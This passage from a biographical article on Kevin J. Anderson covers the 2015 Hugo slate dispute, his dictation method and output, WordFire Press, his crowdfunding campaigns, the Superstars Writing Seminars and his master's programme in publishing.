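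In 2015 the novel became a finalist for the Hugo, one of the main awards in science fiction. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention each nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations go to a final vote. Most members nominate different works, so a few hundred people following one list can take over a category. Two groups published such lists, or slates, that year, and both included Anderson's novel. Mad Genius Club's *What a novel idea* (2015) recommended the Sad Puppies slate to readers who wanted an entertaining story more than a message. *I read the Hugo nominees*, by edschweppe, reproduced the Rabid Puppies slate of the writer and publisher Vox Day. A newspaper article quoted in File 770's *aka The Hugo Chronicles* counted 51 of the 60 Sad Puppies choices and 58 of the 67 Rabid Puppies choices on the initial ballot.

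According to the Sasquan convention's *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015), 263 of the 1,827 people who nominated novels chose Anderson's. Charles Gannon's *Trial by Fire*, which was on the Sad Puppies slate but not the Rabid one, received 199 nominations, so slate voters probably supplied most of Anderson's. Anderson began his announcement, *First Hugo Award Nomination* (2015), with the words "Politics aside, please" and wrote that he had never been up for a Hugo before.

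In the final Hugo vote, members rank the finalists and can rank "No Award" above any they think undeserving. Of 5,653 voters, 251 put *The Dark Between the Stars* first, fewer than had nominated it. Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* won. No Award came fourth and Anderson's novel came last, according to The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Awards*.

Many voters were rejecting the slates. The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Award Winners Announced* (2015) reported that they chose No Award in five categories. MPR News' *Amid a hubbub at the Hugos, 'puppies' see little success* (2015) noted that the film *Guardians of the Galaxy* was the only slate choice to win. But Jim Butcher's *Skin Game*, the other slate novel on the final ballot, got 874 first-choice votes, so the backlash does not fully explain why Anderson's book came last. Reviews of Anderson's book were divided. David Pitt gave it a starred review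 in *Booklist*, while *Kirkus Reviews* said it "forgets to be about something in particular". The blog Dreaming About Other Worlds, in *The Dark Between the Stars by Kevin J. Anderson* (2015), called it "fat, flabby, ponderous".

### Other original books

Anderson and Brian Herbert also wrote together outside the *Dune* universe. Their *Hellhole* trilogy (2011–14) is a space opera about settlers on a planet wrecked by an asteroid. Anderson's *Terra Incognita* (2009–11) is a fantasy trilogy about sailing ships and religious war. He also wrote lyrics for two rock albums based on it, released under the name Roswell Six.

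He had a closer musical partner in Neil Peart, the drummer and lyricist of Rush. The novel *Clockwork Angels* (2012) is steampunk, or science fiction with Victorian-style machinery. A young man travels through carnivals and lost cities in search of the Watchmaker, who keeps everyone in society on schedule. The songs on Rush's album of the same name came first, although Westword says that the band based the album on Anderson and Peart's novels. Anderson recalls in HuffPost that he and Peart worked out the story while climbing Mount Evans in Colorado. Peart then sent him lyrics as he finished them, and Anderson heard rough recordings in January before writing the novel "in a furious burst". In his announcement, *Thinking Big* (2012), Anderson calls the book a novelization. The second and third novels appeared after the album, in 2015 and 2022. But the first novel does more than retell the songs.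 Anderson says in *Writing The Book On Rush's Lyrics* that the album and the novel tell the same story in different ways, and Peart commented on the chapters as he received them.

Dan Shamble is a zombie private detective with a ghost girlfriend and a human policeman for a best friend. Anderson compares the series to *The Naked Gun*, and in *Horn Dogs* the detective investigates a secret society of unicorns. He told The Publishing Performance Show that the first four books sold less well than he had hoped, and he blamed the publisher for releasing them too slowly and charging $15 for the e-books. He took back the rights and now crowdfunds new books. He loves writing them partly because Dune has so little comic relief.

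*Nether Station* (2024) is smaller than his space operas. The horror imprint Weird Tales asked him for a science-fiction novel of cosmic horror, the kind H. P. Lovecraft wrote, in which vast alien powers are indifferent to human beings. Anderson came up with what he calls a haunted house in space. The heroine, an astrophysicist who finds people difficult, must spend five years in a spaceship with other people on the way to a wormhole at the edge of the solar system.

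Anderson had a contract for only one book, so he ended it on the biggest cliffhanger he could think of, to make it hard for the publisher to refuse a sequel. The sequel, *Nether Vortex*, came out on 27 October 2026 and turns the story into a galactic war. Anderson told McLeod (2026), in *Kevin J. Anderson Interview*, that he is normally "a very careful plotter" but had only the vaguest idea how the story would continue. In his *Nether Vortex Review* (2026), McLeod found the prose plain but praised the scale and pace, and gave the book four and a half stars out of five.

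### From outline to finished draft

As with the Dune novels, Anderson works from a chapter outline and dictates on walks, often for a whole day in the mountains. He dictates finished prose, and compares the process to reading aloud an audiobook that exists only in his head.

He sometimes dictates in a landscape that suits the scene. He went to Death Valley to dictate Star Wars chapters about Luke Skywalker's desert planet, and to the snow of the Sierra Nevada for a polar scene. The thin stone fins of the Garden of the Gods, a park in Colorado Springs, inspired some of the Klikiss landscapes.

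In 2002 his full-time assistant, Catherine Sidor, typed up his recordings. In 2003 he told White that his typist of eight or nine years also commented on what she typed. He later used a typing service, and since 2024 he has used MacWhisper. He told The Publishing Performance Show that ChatGPT then adds the commas and quotation marks. He speaks each character's lines in a different voice, which he says helps the software tell the characters apart.

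He revises at the computer. In 2003 he said that a book went through ten to twelve drafts, with Moesta marking up the text.

Anderson gives several reasons for dictating. On a trail, he can't be interrupted by the phone, and he notices sounds and smells that he can use. He thinks his dialogue is better because he has said it aloud, and that when he speaks he hears clumsy runs of sound that a typist might miss. He also claims that dictation "will double your writing speed", but he offers no measurements. He has an interest in recommending dictation because he has written a book about it, *On Being a Dictator*, and teaches workshops on it.

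Anderson says that dictation is a skill that takes practice, like typing, and that people who give up after five minutes have not really tried it. He advises beginners to start by talking through plot ideas on a walk. He relies on walking for his own dictation, so he was frustrated when he broke his foot in 2024 with a book to write, although he still got a lot done by talking in a chair on his back porch. Dictation speeds up only the first draft, since he still has to clean up the transcript and revise it.

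### How much he has written

Anderson told The Colorado Sun that he had written and published about 15 million words. That averages about 79,000 words for each of his roughly 190 books, or about 1,100 words a day since his first novel appeared in 1988. The daily figure overstates his own share, because co-authors wrote parts of many of these books, but it also leaves out everything he cut or rewrote. His pace was much higher in some years. In 2003 he said he was producing a 700-page *Seven Suns* novel and an 800-page Dune novel with Herbert every year, plus two or three other books.

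Published counts of his books do not agree:

| Source | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | 2002 | more than 80 solo and collaborative works |
| Roadrunner Records | September 2012 | over 50 books |
| Rock Cellar Magazine | November 2012 | over 100 books |
| Anderson's blog | April 2015 | over 120 books |
| Moe | 2022 | 175 books |
| Westword | December 2024 | 190 novels |

The two 2012 figures, in Roadrunner Records' *Interview: Kevin J. Anderson* (2012) and Rock Cellar Magazine's *Rush's "Clockwork Angels"*, are only two months apart, so new books cannot explain the difference. Most likely, people count different things. His 54 Lucasfilm projects, for example, include comics, anthologies and pop-up books, and a writer can count all 54 or only the novels. Westword's "190 novels" is almost certainly wrong, since other sources give about the same number for all his books.

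### The critics and "transparent prose"

John Clute, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, writes that Anderson's ambitions seem "more extensive than intensive", but that the "glad energy" of much of his work may be reward enough. Critics similarly fault the space operas for having too many people and events and too little depth. Clute finds the "clean force" of Anderson's writing at its best in the short stories of *Dogged Persistence* (2001).

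Anderson is proud of his plain style. When a reviewer criticized his "completely transparent prose," Anderson took it as a compliment, he told Publishers Weekly. He wants readers to feel that they are inside the story with the characters, and prose that draws attention to itself would get in the way.

This is a good defence of his sentences, and it suits books in which readers must keep track of several wars at once. It does not answer Di Filippo's complaint that the characters stay the same, because plain prose can describe a person who changes. Blaming his speed is less convincing. He wrote *The Dark Between the Stars* very fast, but the faults critics found in it, such as the huge cast and wandering plot, were already in his plan for the series.

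## WordFire Press, the Superstars seminars and university teaching

Both the tie-ins and Anderson's own series depended on advances from large publishers. From about 2008 he could rely on those publishers much less, as readers switched to e-books, the Borders bookshop chain went bankrupt, and the big houses merged. "Everything I thought was stable in my career vanished almost overnight," he told CanvasRebel, an interview site.

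Some of Anderson's sources of work had already shrunk or disappeared. Publishers used to pay him about $15,000 to turn a film script into a paperback, which took three or four weeks, but he told The Creative Penn that they had stopped commissioning such books. In the mid-2000s, sales of his comic fell from perhaps 500,000 copies an issue to 50,000. He also once made the mistake of refusing every new offer for a year to catch up on his contracts, and when he wanted work again, editors had given it to other writers.

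Around 2011, Anderson lay awake a whole night worrying about the changes in publishing. In *Zombie Detectives and the Changing Face of Publishing* (Anderson, 2013), he recalls thinking that he was almost fifty and "unemployable if I can't write fiction". He had just signed contracts that would last him a few years, which gave him time to adapt.

### WordFire Press

Anderson started with his backlist of older titles. About a dozen had gone out of print and he had the rights back, but no traditional publisher wanted to reissue them, he says in Writing to be Read's *Chatting with the Pros*. He turned to indie publishing, in which authors or small presses work outside the large houses, using e-books, direct sales and print on demand. An old title costs little to keep on sale through print on demand because the printer makes a copy only when someone orders it. *Resurrection, Inc.* had never earned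 back its $4,000 advance, but Anderson made more than that within a year of putting it on Kindle, Amazon's e-book service.

He and Moesta run the press together. Sources differ on when it began. Anderson told CanvasRebel that he launched it in 2009, but *Wordfire Press*, an entry in the Worlds Without End science-fiction database, gives 2010. Anderson may not remember the exact year, since he told The Creative Penn that he started indie publishing in "2009, something like that".

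Other authors with out-of-print books then came to him. The best-documented case is Allen Drury's *Advise and Consent* (1959), a novel about a Senate fight over a nominee for Secretary of State. It won the Pulitzer Prize and spent 102 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Shelf Awareness' *Rediscover* (2019). After Drury died in 1998, problems with the rights kept all his books out of print for nearly fifteen years. HuffPost's *Classic Politics* reports that Anderson helped sort out the estate and then acquired the rights to all of Drury's books.

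Drury's estate already had an offer from a university press, which would have paid 20% of net e-book income and needed at least eighteen months to publish. Anderson said that WordFire paid its authors 75% of net e-book income and could have the novel on sale in a month.

The estimate of a month was optimistic. WordFire had the rights by July 2013, but Anderson (2014) did not announce the first three novels until late February 2014, in *Allen Drury political masterpieces reissued by WordFire Press*. That was still less than half the time the university press had wanted. The new *Advise and Consent* added unpublished essays by Drury and recollections by his heirs.

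The 75% rate either did not last or did not apply to everyone. In September 2014 Anderson described an even split with authors, compared with the 25% of net e-book income that traditional publishers typically pay. He also promised "a very generous escape hatch" for authors unhappy with the press, according to BroadwayWorld's *NY Times Bestselling Authors Kevin J. Anderson and Rebecca Moesta Release New* (2014).

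Brian Herbert brought WordFire his own older novels and many of his father's. When *House Atreides* came out in 1999, the only Frank Herbert novels in print were the Dune books. Anderson (2013) announced in *More Herbert Books in Print Format* that by July 2013 every novel Frank Herbert had published was back in print. WordFire had also released two of his previously unpublished novels, *High-Opp* and *Angels' Fall*, and was about to release a third, *A Game of Authors*.

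WordFire then published new books. Brad Torgersen, a young science-fiction writer, gave it his first story collection because he could be selling printed copies a month after he delivered it. With a traditional press, he expected to spend months or years on submissions and then wait at least another year. In February 2016 WordFire hired the novelist D.J. Butler to find more authors, according to BroadwayWorld's *WordFire Press Announces Author D.J. Butler As Its New Acquisitions Editor* (2016).

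WordFire's authors promote one another's books and sell them together at comic conventions, an approach Anderson calls "united artists." In a File 770 interview, he told Carl Slaughter that the press had exhibited at 22 conventions in 2016 and that 1.5 million people had seen it there. That figure must be the total attendance at the shows, which is weak evidence of how many people bought a book. When Slaughter asked for sales figures, Anderson gave none and said that an unknown author who really promotes can outsell a passive big name.

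Two readers who commented on the interview were sceptical of WordFire, though neither described a bad experience with it. One pointed out that large publishers pay for editing, design and marketing up front, and did not see how WordFire could provide these without charging for them. The other was glad to see old books return but called WordFire "a barebones publisher, not an innovative new model". Anderson argued in the interview that nobody has more reason to sell a book than its author, and that WordFire gives authors a say in their covers and help with promotion. That argument does not address editing. Reissued novels have already been edited, so the first reader's objection is strongest for WordFire's original books.

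WordFire had about 80 titles in mid-2013 and nearly 300 by about 2017. Later counts differ. Anderson told CanvasRebel that it had published over 400 titles by more than 100 authors, but the figure in his staff profile at Western Colorado University is over 300. *WordFire Press*, a list by the e-book marketing company Open Road Media, has 316. The figure of over 400 may include books that WordFire no longer sells, such as those of authors who used the escape hatch.

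### Selling directly to readers

Anderson still sells some books to traditional publishers, above all the Dune novels, because those publishers can get them into bookshops everywhere. For other projects he uses Kickstarter, a website where backers pay in advance for work a creator promises to make. He used to think it was for authors begging for money, until the writer Dean Wesley Smith persuaded him that it was a way to give his keenest fans something early. Anderson tried it with a new novel about Dan Shamble, his zombie detective. He says the campaign reached its goal in about half an hour and raised more than three times what the series' former publisher had been paying him.

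Anderson drafts a book before he asks anyone to pay for it. He then orders the cover art, posts an announcement page, and opens the crowdfunding campaign a month later. He runs only two or three campaigns a year because he does not want to ask backers for more money while they are still waiting for the last book. Backers get their copies three or four months before general release. For Anderson, the money replaces the advance a traditional publisher would have paid, and ordinary sales add to it.

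The campaign for a new edition of his *Terra Incognita* trilogy ran from 11 March to 3 April 2025, according to BackerKit (2025), a company that helps creators manage their campaigns. Anderson's page on BackerKit lists eight campaigns:

| Campaign | Goal | Backers | Total raised | Average per backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terra Incognita*, with three rock albums | $10,000 | 702 | $81,918 | $117 |
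| *The Kevin J. Anderson Short Fiction Library* | $5,000 | 912 | $79,644 | $87 |
| *Dragon Business* and *Skeleton in the Closet* | $2,000 | 804 | $46,269 | $58 |
| *Double-Booked* (Dan Shamble) | $2,000 | 643 | $46,241 | $72 |
| *Persephone* | $5,000 | 916 | $42,485 | $46 |
| Dan Shamble "Apocalypse Pack" | $5,000 | 537 | $30,570 | $57 |
| *Sleep with the Fishes* (Dan Shamble) | $5,000 | 648 | $29,950 | $46 |
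| *Bats in the Belfry* (Dan Shamble) | $2,000 | 452 | $23,039 | $51 |

Together they raised about $380,000. Anderson has to pay for printing and shipping the books out of this money, whereas an author keeps an advance. *Terra Incognita* raised the most, but its embossed leather covers and slipcases made it expensive to produce.

The *Short Fiction Library* would probably not exist without Kickstarter. It collects about 150 of Anderson's stories, including one he typed at age eight, in seven hardcover volumes. His New York agent, who had sold million-dollar contracts for him, told him that no publisher would take it.

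Anderson thinks Kickstarter suits authors who already have a following, and Kickstarter's figures support this view. Its staff told The Creative Penn that its 69,000 publishing projects had attracted over $380 million in pledges, an average of about $5,500 each. Anderson's smallest campaign raised about four times that average. Creators also have to deliver what they promise, and Anderson says he never received what he paid for from about 20 of the roughly 50 campaigns he has backed.

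After the COVID pandemic he also began selling books through his own online shop. E-books there cost $3.99, according to the listing for WordFire Press' *Come Nineveh, Come Tyre*, another Drury novel. That is far below the price he had objected to for Dan Shamble.

### The Superstars Writing Seminars

Anderson worked with new writers long before he had a press. He has judged the Writers of the Future contest since 1996, according to the contest's *73. Kevin J. Anderson talks about publishing today and his Masters program* (2020). L. Ron Hubbard started the contest in 1983 for beginners in science fiction and fantasy. It picks twelve winners a year and publishes their work in an anthology. WordFire has published books by several past winners, including Torgersen.

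In March 2010 Anderson and fellow novelists Eric Flint, Brandon Sanderson, Dave Wolverton and Moesta taught the first Superstars Writing Seminar in Pasadena, California. *DVDs and MP3s Available from Superstars Writing Seminars* (Anderson, 2010) lists sessions on the economics of publishing, contracts, agents, self-promotion and selling film rights. In *Superstars Writing Seminar* (2010), an advertisement for the second seminar, in Salt Lake City, Anderson explained that it did not teach people how to write but "how to be a writer."

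Anderson (2014) describes in *Superstars Writing Seminar 2014* how Flint went through a book contract clause by clause, a lawyer explained copyright and trademarks, and a market researcher presented figures on what readers pay for e-books. On the Friday night, students had dinner in groups of five, each with one instructor. By then the seminar had settled in Colorado Springs.

About 70 people attended the Superstars seminar in 2014. In *New Clinics at Superstars Writing Seminar*, Anderson (2015) reported over 100 attendees and 19 speakers for 2015. He also added one-to-one clinics, including one in which the publisher of Baen Books, a science-fiction house, read attendees' cover letters. Three Ravens Publishing's *Have you ever wanted to be a Superstar?*, by a small publisher who attended, calls the price "pretty damned hefty" but argues that it attracts people who want a career rather than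 a hobby.

The 2026 Superstars Writing Seminars registration page describes a registered nonprofit that gives scholarships, funded partly by sales of WordFire anthologies. For $200, attendees could also attend intensive sessions the day before the main seminar, including some on the craft of writing, so the original rule against teaching craft has loosened. The next seminar runs from 4 to 6 February 2027, according to Kowal's *MRK Is an Instructor at the 2027 Superstars Conference*.

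### The publishing degree

In October 2017, Anderson announced that he had become an adjunct professor at what is now Western Colorado University (*I'm a Professor! Certificate in Publishing*, Anderson, 2017). At the time, the publishing programme led to a certificate and took only six to eight students. He was the only finalist for director, but the job required a master's degree, so, having already published about 150 books, he earned a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in fiction at Lindenwood University. He says he loves the teaching, but he also took the job because it comes with health insurance, which American freelancers have to find for themselves.

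He relaunched the programme in 2019, and it now leads to a master's degree. The first year had nine students, and Harrison reported in *Western’s publishing program sees steady growth* that 15 would start in 2023. Anderson had 12 students in early 2026. They study online for most of the year and spend a week on campus in Gunnison, Colorado, at the start and another at the end. The programme takes 15 months and costs about $25,940, according to Western Colorado University's *Graduate Program in Creative Writing*.

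The main group project is an anthology of new stories, which the students take from idea to finished book. In their first summer they choose a theme and write a call for submissions. Draft2Digital, a company that distributes e-books for indie authors, gives $5,000 a year to pay the contributors. For the 2023 anthology, *Merciless Mermaids*, the rate was six cents a word, so $5,000 would buy about 83,000 words.

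Professional pay attracts many writers. The *Merciless Mermaids* students read nearly 600 submissions and chose 30. For a more recent anthology, *Into the Deep Dark Woods*, 12 students working in teams went through 998. Around mid-November, the students argue over the finalists in a meeting Anderson calls the "Thunderdome", he told Indie Author Magazine, "because two stories enter and one story leaves". They then write the rejections, send contracts, edit the stories with their authors, and design and market the book. WordFire publishes it, and the students launch it at a signing in Gunnison in their second summer. The profits pay for later students' projects, according to Western Colorado University's *Publications in the Creative Writing Graduate Program*.

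The first anthology, *Monsters, Movies & Mayhem*, had 23 stories and received a starred review in *Publishers Weekly*. Rourke reported in *Western Anthology Named Finalist in Colorado Book Awards* that it was a finalist, and Anderson says it won.

Each student also reissues a public-domain book on their own. They have to find an old copy and compare it with their text line by line, because a later edition may contain changes that are still under copyright. Then they typeset the book, design a cover and ask someone notable for a foreword.

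Anderson told Indie Author Magazine that there are about half a dozen other master's degrees in publishing and that, as far as he can see, they prepare people for jobs in New York. His students learn how the New York publishers work, but they also learn to run their own press, and they graduate with two published books that carry their names.

There is little evidence on what graduates do afterwards. By 2024, 53 students had finished the degree. Anderson told The Creative Penn that "something like 60%" of graduates now work as writers or publishers or elsewhere in publishing, but he was inviting applications in the same interview and did not say how he had counted. The figure includes an unknown number of people who already had such work when they enrolled. Mark Leslie Lefebvre, who graduated in 2024 and says he learned something valuable, had worked in the book business since 1992 and had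 been a guest speaker on the programme before enrolling. Another graduate, in Writing to be Read's *Earn an M.A. in Publishing at Western Colorado State University*, credits the degree with giving her practical experience and a group of colleagues she still relied on three years later.
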